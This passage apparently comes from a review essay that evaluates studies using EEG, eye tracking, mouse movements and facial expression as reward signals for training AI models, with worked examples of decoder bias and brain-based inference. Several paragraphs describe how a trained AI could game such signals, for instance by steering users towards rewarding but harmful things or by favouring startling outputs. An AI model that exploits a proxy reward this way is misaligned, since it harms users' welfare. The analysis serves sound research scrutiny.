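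| Text with random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the first decoder's improvement over guessing comes from the text, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 79.3%. The EEG adds another 3.6 points, or about 130 correct judgements in 3,640. This is unsurprising, since a language model can usually classify a review as favourable or unfavourable from its words.

The noise made the decoder worse, so the EEG probably helped by adding some information about sentiment, not merely by adding more inputs. A stricter control would have used real EEG from the wrong sentences. The readers were also trying to judge the sentiment, which may have made it easier to detect than in someone reading for pleasure.

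This experiment labels the positive sentence as the preferred one, whatever the reader thought of it. Someone who found a glowing review silly, or enjoyed a savage one, is still recorded as preferring the praise. The decoder therefore learned to recognise positive sentiment, not what the reader wanted to read, and GPT-2 learned to praise films. The trained version would be worse for someone who wanted an honest opinion of a bad film.

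Harada and Oseki also compared EEG with other sources of feedback. Human annotators had rated 47 of the sentences, which gave 506 pairs. Harada and Oseki trained copies of GPT-2 on these pairs using the human ratings, the text-only decoder's judgements or the judgements of the decoder with EEG. The copy trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better. But all three sources were used to identify the more positive sentence, and the two decoders were right about most pairs, so similar results were likely. The comparison can't show whether EEG captures anything that ratings miss.

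The experiment did not save any labelling either. Harada and Oseki plan to train a decoder on a small set of labelled recordings and then apply it to a much larger unlabelled set. But in the experiment, they trained it with labels for nine tenths of the sentences and applied it to the remaining tenth.

### People comparing two answers

The dataset *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is closer to ordinary RLHF. It contains EEG recordings from 21 people as they judged pairs of answers from vision-language models, which respond to pictures as well as text. The recordings contained some information about people's preferences, and matched human labels better than they matched labels from an AI system.

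The researchers then combined the EEG with existing reward models. The combination did better with real EEG than with noise, but no better than the reward models alone. Together with Harada and Oseki's results, this suggests that EEG contains information about people's judgements, but that a model can already infer much of it from the answer. For a developer deciding whether to buy headsets, the comparison with a good reward model is therefore more useful than the comparison with noise, which is much easier to beat.

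The match with human labels is still interesting because developers increasingly use AI systems to produce labels. A signal that follows human judgement where human and AI labels differ would be useful for checking the AI labels. Nobody has yet shown that EEG does this better than asking a few more people.

### Moral reactions, agreement and factual errors

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, analysed EEG from 13 students for three reactions that a chatbot might learn from: noticing that something is morally charged, agreeing or disagreeing with it, and noticing a factual error. They had used questionnaires to help select students with similar, broadly egalitarian views, so that they could predict which statements the students would find objectionable.

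In the moral task, participants watched 16 news clips of about a minute each, on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. After each clip they read ten statements, which the researchers had written but presented as YouTube comments from strangers. The words appeared one at a time, and only the last one revealed the position. Participants then pressed a button to agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. The statements after a clip about Iran included one that women there deserve more independence and another that women who don't cover their heads should be imprisoned. A second task used the same format for 160 statements of general knowledge, some plainly false, such as that a baby cat is called a puppy.

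The decoder used the average voltage at 64 electrodes in twelve short windows, from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the decisive word. Gherman and Zander trained it separately for each person on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest:

| What the decoder had to distinguish | Accuracy during calibration | Accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged words from neutral words | 78% | 76% |
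| Agreement from disagreement | 49% | 52% |
| True statements from false ones | 66% | 62% |

The 78% figure for moral salience (whether a word stands out as morally important) is the most impressive, but it comes from an uneven comparison. The moral words ended their sentences, appeared after a cross in the middle of the screen and had more emotional content, while the neutral words, such as "generally" or "idea", came from the middle of sentences. Gherman and Zander acknowledge that the decoder may have responded to these differences as well as to morality.

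The decoder did no better than guessing when distinguishing agreement from disagreement, a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Even during calibration, it beat chance for only one of the 13 people. Conditions were favourable, with strong statements, emotive clips and participants chosen for their shared views. The researchers had also removed the roughly one in ten trials in which someone's answer did not match the expected one. An earlier analysis of data from two other experiments had also failed to distinguish the two reactions.

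This failure matters more for training than the success with salience. A reward has to be higher for better answers, and a detector of moral reactions cannot provide such a reward if it responds equally to approval and outrage. It might still help a chatbot recognise that a subject is sensitive, as Gherman and Zander suggest.

The result for factual errors is modest but more useful. The decoder beat chance during calibration for 12 of the 13 people. Its test accuracy was 62%, which fell to 59% when the researchers removed signals that probably came from outside the brain, such as eye and muscle activity. Almost any adult would spot these errors. A chatbot's most harmful mistakes tend to be those the user does not notice, so the decoder would have no reaction to detect. A misinformed user might even react to a correct answer as if it were wrong.

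### From reading to conversation

Participants in that study read isolated words at a fixed pace, so the software could look for a reaction at exactly the right time. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) applied decoders from controlled tasks to spoken conversation. It was a pilot with four people, two for workload and two for agreement.

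To decode agreement, the researchers first trained a decoder while the two participants watched a cursor jump around a grid, with jumps towards the target counted as correct and all jumps away from it as incorrect. The decoder reached 67% accuracy for one participant and 64% for the other, and anything above about 56% was better than chance. The participants then talked to an AI agent that completed sentences in either expected ways or unexpected ones, such as a character tasting mould in a bowl of soup.

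During the conversation, the decoder's output fluctuated constantly, with no clear response to the decisive words. It fluctuated similarly when the researchers ran it continuously over the grid recordings it was trained on. They did not analyse the agreement results further. A decoder trained on the second after a known event apparently needs the timing of each new event, which nobody can easily supply in free conversation. An unexpected word also differs from a cursor moving the wrong way because it may be a joke, a surprising fact or good writing instead of a mistake.

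A decoder for mental workload, meaning how hard a person is thinking, transferred better. The researchers trained it on periods of subtraction and rest, then applied it to a spelling contest that an AI agent ran, with words from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". One participant's estimated workload rose steadily over the ten rounds. The other's rose until about the seventh round and then fell, with no statistically significant overall trend. The researchers think this person may have given up on the hardest words.

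Workload is easier to track because it lasts for minutes, so the software can average over a whole round. But it is a questionable reward, because a tutor that reduces a student's effort may be explaining well or giving away the answers.

### EEG as a signal to try again

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, measured something closer to the user's own preference. Ten people each completed 130 trials in which they read a prompt, saw an image an AI model had made from it, and twice rated the image as satisfactory or not. The researchers excluded trials where the two ratings differed, reasoning that mixed feelings do not produce a clear brain signal.

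The best decoder, a network that other researchers had already trained on large collections of EEG, recognised satisfaction with 80.7% accuracy. A much simpler classifier reached 77.9%. Accuracy peaked between one and two seconds before the button press, then fell as the press approached. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder detected an evaluation of the image rather than preparation to move a finger.

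Before measuring accuracy, Zhang and colleagues removed cases in which people were unsure, so these figures apply to people with settled opinions. A live system also has to deal with unsure users. The recordings came from a period they located by counting back from the button press, but the system is meant partly for people with severe speech or movement impairments, who may be unable to press a button. All ten participants were healthy.

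The EEG did not change the weights of any model, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. It worked as a gate:

1. An image model produces a picture from the prompt.
2. The user looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that the user is satisfied.
3. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system accepts the picture and stops.
4. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the picture with the original request and rewrites the prompt. The image model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

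Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven image models. The share of satisfactory images rose for all of them, from 3% to 28% for the weakest and from 58% to 95% for Seedream 4.0, which had the highest final score. Average human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 rose less, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Seedream's rating rose by only 0.1 despite its 37-point rise in satisfactory images, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

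It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the EEG. The comparison was with the first picture, so the system had the advantage of extra attempts and a second AI model that could identify what was wrong. If rewriting the prompt had no effect, every new Seedream picture would have the same 58% chance of being satisfactory. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would then accept about 46 good pictures and 8 bad ones out of every 100, so about 85% of the accepted pictures would be good. The reported figure was 95%, so the rewriting probably helped too.

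Zhang and colleagues argue that scores rose steadily over five rounds because the EEG kept guiding the model towards what the user wanted. But the EEG supplied only a yes or no, and the rewriting model supplied every specific correction. In one example, the prompt specified seven ice cubes and three coins, and the first picture did not match. An AI model that can count objects could have corrected this without knowing anything about the user. To measure the EEG's contribution, researchers would have to compare it with a random yes or no, a system that always rewrites the prompt a few times, and a button the user presses to answer yes or no.

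### Eye movements during a choice

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and Bai, 2026) tracked the gaze of 30 people as they chose between two AI-generated images, for 1,800 trials in total. People looked longer and more often at the image they later chose, and their gaze shifted towards it about a second before the decision. These patterns predicted the choice with 68% accuracy.

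This prediction is of little use when the person is about to choose anyway, because the choice itself is a better label. Predicting confidence is more promising. Gaze distinguished confident decisions from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, and uncertain people looked back and forth between the images more often. Developers could use this to give uncertain choices less weight in training, as Donoso suggests doing with brain signals. They could also compare this method with asking people how sure they are.

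Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used predicted gaze instead of recordings. They used existing models to predict how long an average reader would look at each word of a chatbot's answer, then gave those predictions to a reward model along with the text. On one collection of human preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from about 66% to between 70% and 72% with the best settings. On a second, harder collection, it rose from about 54% to between 59% and 62%.

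The predicted gaze depends only on the text, so it contains no information about the person who judged the answer. It may help because the gaze models learned from real readers which words are difficult or important. The extra network layers that process the predictions may also have helped, because the reward model used for comparison lacked those layers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not use the improved reward models to train a language model, and they name this as a next step.

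### Mouse movements and webcams

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, took this step with real users. Paid online workers chose subjects they wanted to learn about and asked AI models at least three questions. In about half of the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. After quality checks, the data covered 59 people.

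The workers' choices were hard to predict from the text alone. Reward models that saw only the questions and answers predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any training on the data, did so 53% of the time. All the answers came from capable models, and the workers did not know the subjects well, so there were few obvious errors to base a choice on.

Chang and colleagues then trained a different kind of model on reading behaviour, such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far they got. It reached 64% with mouse and gaze, 63% with the mouse alone and 61% with gaze alone. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the data they later tested on. Without that selection, the model with mouse and gaze reached 61%, still better than text alone.

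To find out whether better predictions lead to better models, they used each set of predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training:

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting the workers' choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Webcam gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
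| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better language models. The most accurate one, the combined model, brought a gain of 0.19, compared with 0.35 with mouse data alone. Chang and colleagues think the combined model had picked up noise from the webcam data, which hurt longer answers in particular. The difference between the two gains is only about twice its statistical uncertainty, so their order could change in a larger experiment.

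The last row is the most surprising, since the reward models were trained to predict exactly these choices. But the training methods differed, so the result doesn't show that mouse movements are a better source of preferences than people's own statements. Each predicted preference came with a confidence score, and the researchers used a version of direct preference optimisation that gives more weight to confident cases. The workers' choices had no such score, so the researchers trained on them with a more ordinary version. A fair test would ask workers how strongly they prefer an answer and use that as the weight.

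A small human evaluation supported part of the result. For 30 prompts and one language model, people rated the answers higher after training with mouse and gaze data, but not after training with text alone. They did not rate the version trained with mouse data alone, which had the largest gain as measured by GPT-4.1 mini.

Standard RLHF requires a reward model that can judge new answers nobody has read, but this one needs mouse or gaze data for every answer it scores. A company with millions of users could collect such data from normal use, and Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people without consent.

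### Between behaviour and internal states

Mouse movements were useful largely because long answers did not fit in their boxes. Workers had to move the mouse to an answer to scroll through it, so the mouse's position showed which answer they were reading and how far they had got. For short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly related, and the model relied more on gaze. The advantage from training with mouse data was also larger for longer answers, rising from 0.22 points for short ones to 0.43 for long ones. Much of the signal might disappear on a larger screen or in a voice conversation.

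Scrolling and looking are therefore observable behaviour, or A(t) in Donoso's notation. Unlike ratings, they are not usually meant as judgements. Researchers use them as evidence of attention, interest or doubt, which are internal states. People can also control them, and a user who knows that scrolling counts as praise can scroll on purpose or stop.

Attention also differs from approval. On average, workers read further in the answers they preferred, but someone who reads a paragraph three times may admire it, be confused by it or suspect a mistake. As with the brain decoders, Chang and colleagues could interpret the movements only because the workers also stated their preferences.

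The gains in the table below are not directly comparable, because some baselines are simple guessing and others are trained reward models.

| Study | Participants | Signal | Target | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | 12 | EEG during reading | The more positive film review | Text alone, 79.3% | 3.6 points |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | 21 | EEG while comparing answers | The preferred answer | Existing reward models | None |
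| Gherman and Zander | 13 | EEG during word-by-word reading | Moral salience, agreement, factual error | Guessing, about 50% | On test data, 26 points for salience and 12 for error; none for agreement |
| Mihić Zidar and colleagues | 4 | EEG during spoken conversation | Workload, agreement | No numerical baseline in conversation | Workload rose with difficulty, clearly in one of two people; no clear response for agreement |
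| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | EEG while viewing images | Satisfaction with an image | The first image generated | 11 to 41 points more satisfactory images, partly from rewritten prompts |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 30 | Gaze while comparing images | The chosen image | Guessing, 50% | 18 points |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | None recorded | Gaze predicted from text | The preferred answer | Text alone, about 66% and 54% on two collections | 4 to 6 and 5 to 9 points with the best settings |
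| Chang and colleagues | 59 | Mouse and webcam gaze | The preferred answer | Text alone, 55% | 9 points, or 5 without selecting measurements in advance |

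## What a decoded signal measures

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

A decoder learns which brain activity goes with a labelled state, then infers the state from the activity, as *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* explains. Researchers judge it by how often it agrees with labels that people supplied. If the labels are ratings, a decoder that matches them perfectly adds no information to them, and researchers usually count any disagreement as the decoder's mistake. Yet several of the proposals depend on decoders being right when ratings are wrong.

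The usual way of preparing the data makes such cases hard to find. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander excluded some trials from both the training and test data, including those in which a participant pressed "uncertain". This is a sensible way to get clean examples, but people's ratings most need help when they are unsure. The labels in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* did not depend on the viewers' opinions, so a performance could be labelled "bad" even if the viewer had not noticed anything wrong.

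A decoder can become more accurate than its labels if the errors in them are random. Suppose raters press the wrong button for one answer in five, at random. Each pattern of brain activity still gets the right label four times out of five. With enough examples, the decoder learns which patterns indicate satisfaction and can be right even about answers that raters mislabelled. Tested against the same labels, a perfect decoder would score only 80%. But if raters press "satisfied" after every flattering answer, whether they liked it or not, the decoder learns to treat the response to flattery as satisfaction.

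Developers could also train a decoder on topics where people have no reason to misreport their satisfaction, then apply it to topics where they do. For example, they might train it with ratings of recipes and use it on advice about a user's weight. This assumes that satisfaction produces the same brain signals in both settings, which nobody can check without trustworthy labels for the advice. Some outside evidence would help, such as whether users still follow the advice after a month. If brain readings predicted this better than ratings did, developers would have a good reason to trust the readings more, though they would still be relying on behaviour to correct the ratings, which are themselves behaviour.

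### From an active brain region to a mental state

Researchers sometimes infer a state from the brain region that is active, without training a decoder. For example, because rewards activate the striatum, they conclude from activity there that the person found something rewarding. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. He cites a study in which the striatum of mother rats was more active while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine, but this would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

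Bayes' theorem shows how much such an observation is worth:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{region active}\mid\text{process})}{P(\text{region active}\mid\text{no process})}$$

Poldrack estimated the fraction for language and Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain known for its role in speech. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). The fraction is therefore about 2.3. Seeing the activity should raise a 50% estimate that a task involved language to 69%, and a 10% estimate to 20%. By a common convention, any value below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions were more informative, with a value of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

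These numbers are rough because the database covered only part of the literature and sorted experiments into coarse categories. But the regions that Donoso wants to use for training also have many functions. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) links the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to value, thoughts about oneself, moral judgement and planning. It links the ventral striatum to responses to food, money, social contact and humour. A chatbot that learned from activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could therefore earn rewards by getting users to think about themselves.

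Donoso also suggests the anterior cingulate cortex as a source of signals that a line of reasoning is unreliable. This region responds to conflicting information, but *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that it responds to gaining and losing rewards too. Training on its signals might therefore penalise a sound reasoning step just because a lot of money depended on it.

Donoso accepts that reverse inference is not straightforward but considers it valid, and Poldrack agrees that it has some use. It works best when the task already makes the process likely. This helps Donoso's case, because people asked to rate answers are probably evaluating them. If the chance that they are is 80% before looking at the brain data, evidence as strong as in the language example raises it to 90%. But a reward depends on whether the evaluation was favourable, and we can't tell that from the instructions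 or from the fact that the region is active.

A better approach is to train decoders on activity patterns across the whole brain, using data from many studies. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, which Poldrack co-wrote, argues that such decoders can identify the mental process a pattern implies, whereas a decoder trained on one study may only recognise the task. A later paper, *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, still describes a sound basis for reverse inference as something to hope for.

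A trained decoder has only learned to separate the conditions in its training data. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing conditions that match as closely as possible except for the process of interest. It advises against using rest for comparison, because resting people may be thinking about their shopping or a recent argument. The workload decoder in the pilot study of spoken conversation learned to distinguish people doing subtraction from people at rest. Its output may reflect effort, but it may also reflect handling numbers or simply having something to do.

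Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. Someone can pause for a long time before giving a rating because they are unsure or because they are distracted. The weakness of reverse inference is therefore a reason to test brain signals as strictly as any other evidence, but not to prefer ratings automatically.

### Strong reactions and favourable ones

Salience is how much something stands out or matters to a person, whether it is good or bad. Suppose value runs from −2 for a food that someone hates to +2 for one they love. Salience is roughly the same number without its sign, so both foods score 2 and a food the person is indifferent to scores 0. A system that learned from salience would serve the food they hate as readily as the one they love.

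Some brain regions separate value from salience better than others. In *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, people looked at pictures of foods and decided whether they would eat them after the scan. Activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex followed value. The insula responded strongly to both loved and hated foods, and the ventral striatum showed a mixture of value and salience. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* found the same mixture in the ventral striatum of 18 people who were waiting for rewards or punishments. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, it found a significant effect of value but not of salience. This region therefore looks like a better source of a reward signal for training AI than the ventral striatum, though a study of 18 people could have missed a moderate effect of salience.

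The evidence from EEG is more contested. Much of it concerns the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after someone learns an outcome. In the standard account, a larger dip means the outcome was worse than expected, which would make it a convenient negative reward. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a larger dip when people missed a reward than when they won one. But the dip was also larger when people escaped a loss than when they suffered one, even though escaping the loss was the better outcome.

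Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) used money and painful electric shocks in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, and likewise interpreted the response as a sign of salience. *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* studied how people react to others' judgements of them. The dip was larger after unexpected feedback generally, not specifically after feedback that was worse than expected.

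In many experiments errors are rare, so bad outcomes are also unexpected, as *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out. The robot experiments have this problem too, so their decoders may have learned to detect unexpected movements rather than bad ones. If so, they would also penalise a robot for a good movement that the person didn't expect.

Newer evidence suggests that at least part of the response reflects whether an outcome is good. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) reports that as people learned which cues predicted a reward, the positive response to good outcomes faded and a similar response appeared when they saw the cue. The response to bad outcomes hardly changed. If salience had been the cause, both responses should have changed, since good and bad outcomes both mattered to the participants.

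Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the response. According to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, the average voltage reflects whether the outcome was good or bad, while the distance from one peak to the next reflects how unexpected it was. Developers could therefore use the average voltage and make good and bad outcomes equally common during calibration. This removes one source of confusion but may leave no usable signal. Gherman and Zander used equal numbers of agreeable and objectionable statements, and their decoder could not tell agreement from disagreement.

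### Why more data can favour the wrong output

A decoder's random errors do less damage than errors that depend on what the person is looking at. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time, both for people who approve of an output and for people who don't. If a share p of people approve, the average reading is:

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

Output A, which 70% of people approve of, gets an average reading of 0.62. Output B, which 60% approve of, gets 0.56. The true difference of 0.10 has shrunk to 0.06, but A still ranks higher, and more data will make that ranking more certain. Repeated readings of one person also help. If their errors are independent, the majority of five readings is right 94% of the time.

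Now suppose that B is more startling than A and that the decoder sometimes mistakes a startled reaction for approval:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve | 70% | 60% |
| Approval that the decoder detects | 80% | 80% |
| Disapproval that it reads as approval | 20% | 50% |
| Average reading | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average after taking the majority of five readings | 0.68 | 0.77 |

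B now wins although fewer people approve of it. It wins about four times in five with 100 readings of each output, and almost always with 1,000. Taking the majority of five readings increases B's lead from 6 points to 9, because it corrects most of the random errors but none of the bias. B would win whenever the decoder misread more than 35% of the disapproval of B.

The decoder is right 80% of the time for A and 68% of the time for B. A test with equal numbers of both would give a respectable overall accuracy of 74%, which gives little indication of that difference.

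Developers can correct the bias if they know how large it is. If m is the average reading, h the share of approval that the decoder detects and f the share of disapproval that it reads as approval, then:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

For B this gives (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.6, which is correct. To find f for startling outputs, however, developers would have to ask people who saw them whether they approved. They would also have to measure f again as training moves the policy towards new kinds of output. They could do this for a small sample and still collect most feedback from the decoder. The readings would then supplement ratings, as Donoso suggests, but could not replace them.

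### What a face shows

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. In an influential 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make the face without feeling the emotion.

Some emotions seem to have no facial expression of their own. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) gives jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude as examples, and says that pride and shame show in the body instead of the face. It argues that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on how displaying it helped and harmed our ancestors. If displays are mainly for other people, someone alone with a chatbot may show little even when the feeling is strong.

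Observers also read less from faces than the standard catalogue of emotions suggests. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which researchers asked members of indigenous communities to label facial expressions in their own words. People from different cultures agreed on how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, but not on which emotion it was. Earlier studies may have found more agreement because participants chose from a list of emotions, where pleasantness and intensity are often enough to identify the "correct" one.

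This is less of a problem for training an AI system, because a reward needs only a number for how pleasant something was, and software does not have to distinguish sadness from fear to provide one. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* also argues that sensitive cameras might detect differences that people miss. But the labelling studies show what observers see in a face, not what the person feels. *From seeing to showing* (2026) notes that the field has mostly studied how people perceive expressions rather than how they produce them.

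*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared faces with reported feelings. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotive videos and reported at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling. Their facial movements predicted the average feeling for each video very accurately. But individuals varied greatly, and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

A decoded signal can be accurate for group averages but inaccurate for individuals. Suppose individual differences in expression are three times as large as the differences between videos. One viewer's expression would then correlate at only 0.32 with a video's typical effect, while the average across 100 viewers would correlate at 0.96. Facial coding could therefore work for a company that wants to know which of its videos audiences enjoy. A personal assistant has only one user's face to learn from, and if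 that user frowns when concentrating, averaging many of their frowns will not correct the error.

### New people, other days and other devices

The fNIRS study of people watching robots and games shows how much a decoder depends on whose data it learned from. The scores below are F1 scores, and for models trained on groups they are ranges across the six combinations of task and condition:

| Data used to train the decoder | Good or bad performance (chance 0.50) | Three levels of performance (chance 0.33) |
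|---|---|---|
| The same person only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that included the person | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| A group without the person | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| A group, plus a fifth of the new person's data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

None of the decoders trained on one person worked for another. The researchers also trained models to estimate how far the program's actions were from good ones. These models explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training data, but did not work for new people. In the best case, adding some of the new person's data raised the share explained from 1% to 23%.

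The scores for people already in the training data could be too high. The software cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, with a new window starting every second or two, so neighbouring windows contained much of the same signal. If some neighbours went into the training set and others into the test set, the decoder could score well by matching test windows to overlapping training windows. New people have no windows in the training set, so their lower scores better indicate how the method would work for customers.

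A decoder also has to give similar readings for the same person on different days. Researchers call this test-retest reliability and usually express it as a correlation between two sessions. A reading's correlation with any other measure can't be higher than the square root of its reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71, even with a perfect measure of satisfaction.

Gherman and Zander's chatbot study did not test whether a decoder still works after the person has slept badly, changed medication or put the cap on slightly differently. Participants completed all their tasks in about three and a half hours, so each person's training and test data came from the same session. Gherman and Zander say that current systems still need a lengthy calibration for each task, person and type of electrode. A user might therefore have to give a writing assistant many ratings before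 it could use the decoded signal instead.

*Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reported in 2017 that decoders were highly accurate on narrow tasks, but that there was little evidence they would work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in new populations.

Donoso replies that neuroscientists routinely deal with noise and individual differences, and have methods for aligning signals across people. Large shared collections of recordings could also help, as could models trained on several types of recording at once. These approaches could plausibly help software recognise the same pattern in different people, but comparing its strength is harder. Suppose one user finds an answer mildly annoying and another is horrified by it. If the software adjusts everyone's readings to the same range, the annoyance may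 count as much as the horror. If it does not, people whose signals are stronger at the scalp will have more influence on the model. Ratings have a similar problem, since one person's two stars may be another's three, but they are not affected by how well a recording cap fits.

### Which word caused the response

A learning system can improve the details of an answer only if the reaction can be traced to the part that caused it. Blood-oxygen responses peak five seconds after the event, by which time a person reading four words a second has read 20 more words. Responses to closely spaced events also overlap, and Jones and colleagues explain that researchers can't separate them if the events come too close together or in a regular pattern. For the clearest signal, they recommend alternating 30-second blocks, each long enough to read about 120 words.

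The study of robots and games labelled each window of signal according to what was happening at its last moment. If the robot began to fail just before a window ended, the window missed most of the viewer's response, so the decoder learned to associate "bad" with a recording mostly from before the failure. This did limited harm because the robot kept failing until the end of the attempt, which produced many later windows with the right label. A single false sentence in an otherwise good answer would not produce these later windows.

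EEG is fast enough to measure responses to single words, but using it this way is harder at ordinary reading speed. Gherman and Zander's decoder needed the signal up to 0.8 seconds after each decisive word, which stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. At four words a second, a reader would reach three more words before the decoder had all the signal it needed for the first. The software would also need an eye tracker to identify which word the person was reading. The researchers had to exclude four of the 18 participants because their eye-tracking data were too noisy.

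Even perfect eye tracking shows only what the person was looking at when the reaction occurred. Someone who realises while reading the last sentence that the first paragraph was wrong will react then. If the system penalises the words they were looking at, it will remove the sentence that exposed the mistake.

Reactions to delayed results may also look different. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) found that the brain's response to immediate feedback depended on how unexpected the feedback was, but its response to delayed feedback did not. A decoder that learned from immediate reactions could therefore fail when a user finds out later that advice was bad.

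Scoring whole answers, as in Donoso's main method, avoids most of these problems. Developers who want finer feedback could test the effect of a passage by showing some readers an answer with it and others the same answer without it, then comparing the average readings. This works even with slow signals and does not require matching responses to individual words. It also works with ratings, which removes one supposed advantage of moment-by-moment brain signals.

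### From neural value to welfare

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could measure value in the brain exactly, they would still have to show that a higher reading means the person is better off. In *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025), a student at University College London, distinguishes between the neural signal, the quantity it stands for in a model of decision-making, and the person's welfare. Zhu argues that brain data can inform judgements about welfare only through such a model and an explicit standard of what is good for someone.

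The best-studied quantity is the reward prediction error:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here r is the reward a person has just received, V(s) the value they expected from the situation, V(s′) the value they expect from the next one and γ the discount factor. The firing rate of dopamine neurons roughly follows δ. They fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, respond little to a fully expected one and fire less than usual when an expected reward does not come.

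A perfect reading of δ would therefore show how much better something was than expected, not how good it was. Suppose a writing assistant's suggestions are always worth 0.8 to a user, who has come to expect this. If we ignore future rewards, δ is zero every time. Another assistant's suggestions are worth 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so the user expects 0.6 and δ is either +0.4 or −0.4. If the instrument detects bursts but misses dips, the erratic assistant gets an average reward of 0.2 and the reliable one gets zero, although the reliable one is more useful.

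Signals that follow value itself avoid this problem. But Zhu stresses that they also depend on expectations, mood and context, and may reflect how much a person wants something rather than how much they like it.

Addiction shows where the standard of welfare comes in. Zhu uses a model in which the value that drives an action, U, combines a long-run view and a short-run one:

$$U=\lambda\,u_{\text{long}}+(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{short}}$$

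Suppose a cigarette is worth −5 to a smoker in the long run and +4 in the short run. If λ, the weight on the long-run value, is 0.6, the total is −1.4 and the smoker declines. If the sight of a lighter lowers λ to 0.3, the total becomes +1.3 and the smoker lights up. Brain recordings might provide evidence that λ fell, but they can't show that an assistant should serve the long-run view, which Zhu calls a normative choice. The recordings may also fit another explanation, such as a change in the smoker's condition that really does make a cigarette worth more at that moment.

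People can easily miss the same step when they like the conclusion. They may react strongly to pictures of environmental damage but do nothing about it, and campaigners could present the brain response as proof of hidden concern. Zhu replies that the response is a reason for stricter policy only if someone has argued that reactions such as guilt or awe are part of what makes people's lives better or worse.

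Zhu proposes that designers state and defend their standard of welfare, then use brain data as evidence about how people value things and choose. Otherwise, an AI system that maximised activity in the striatum could lead users towards things that are rewarding now but bad for them later. The paper contains no experiment, but the warning doesn't depend on one because it follows from what the signal represents.

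For someone who believes that welfare consists entirely of pleasure, an accurate measure of pleasure would be enough. But this belief is itself the explicit standard that Zhu asks for, and many people reject it. Ratings and choices don't prove that something is good for a person either, but a user who gives an answer four stars has at least made a judgement and can change it after thinking again. A brain response involves no such judgement, so the developers have to decide for the user what it counts for.

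## How a system can raise the reading by changing the person

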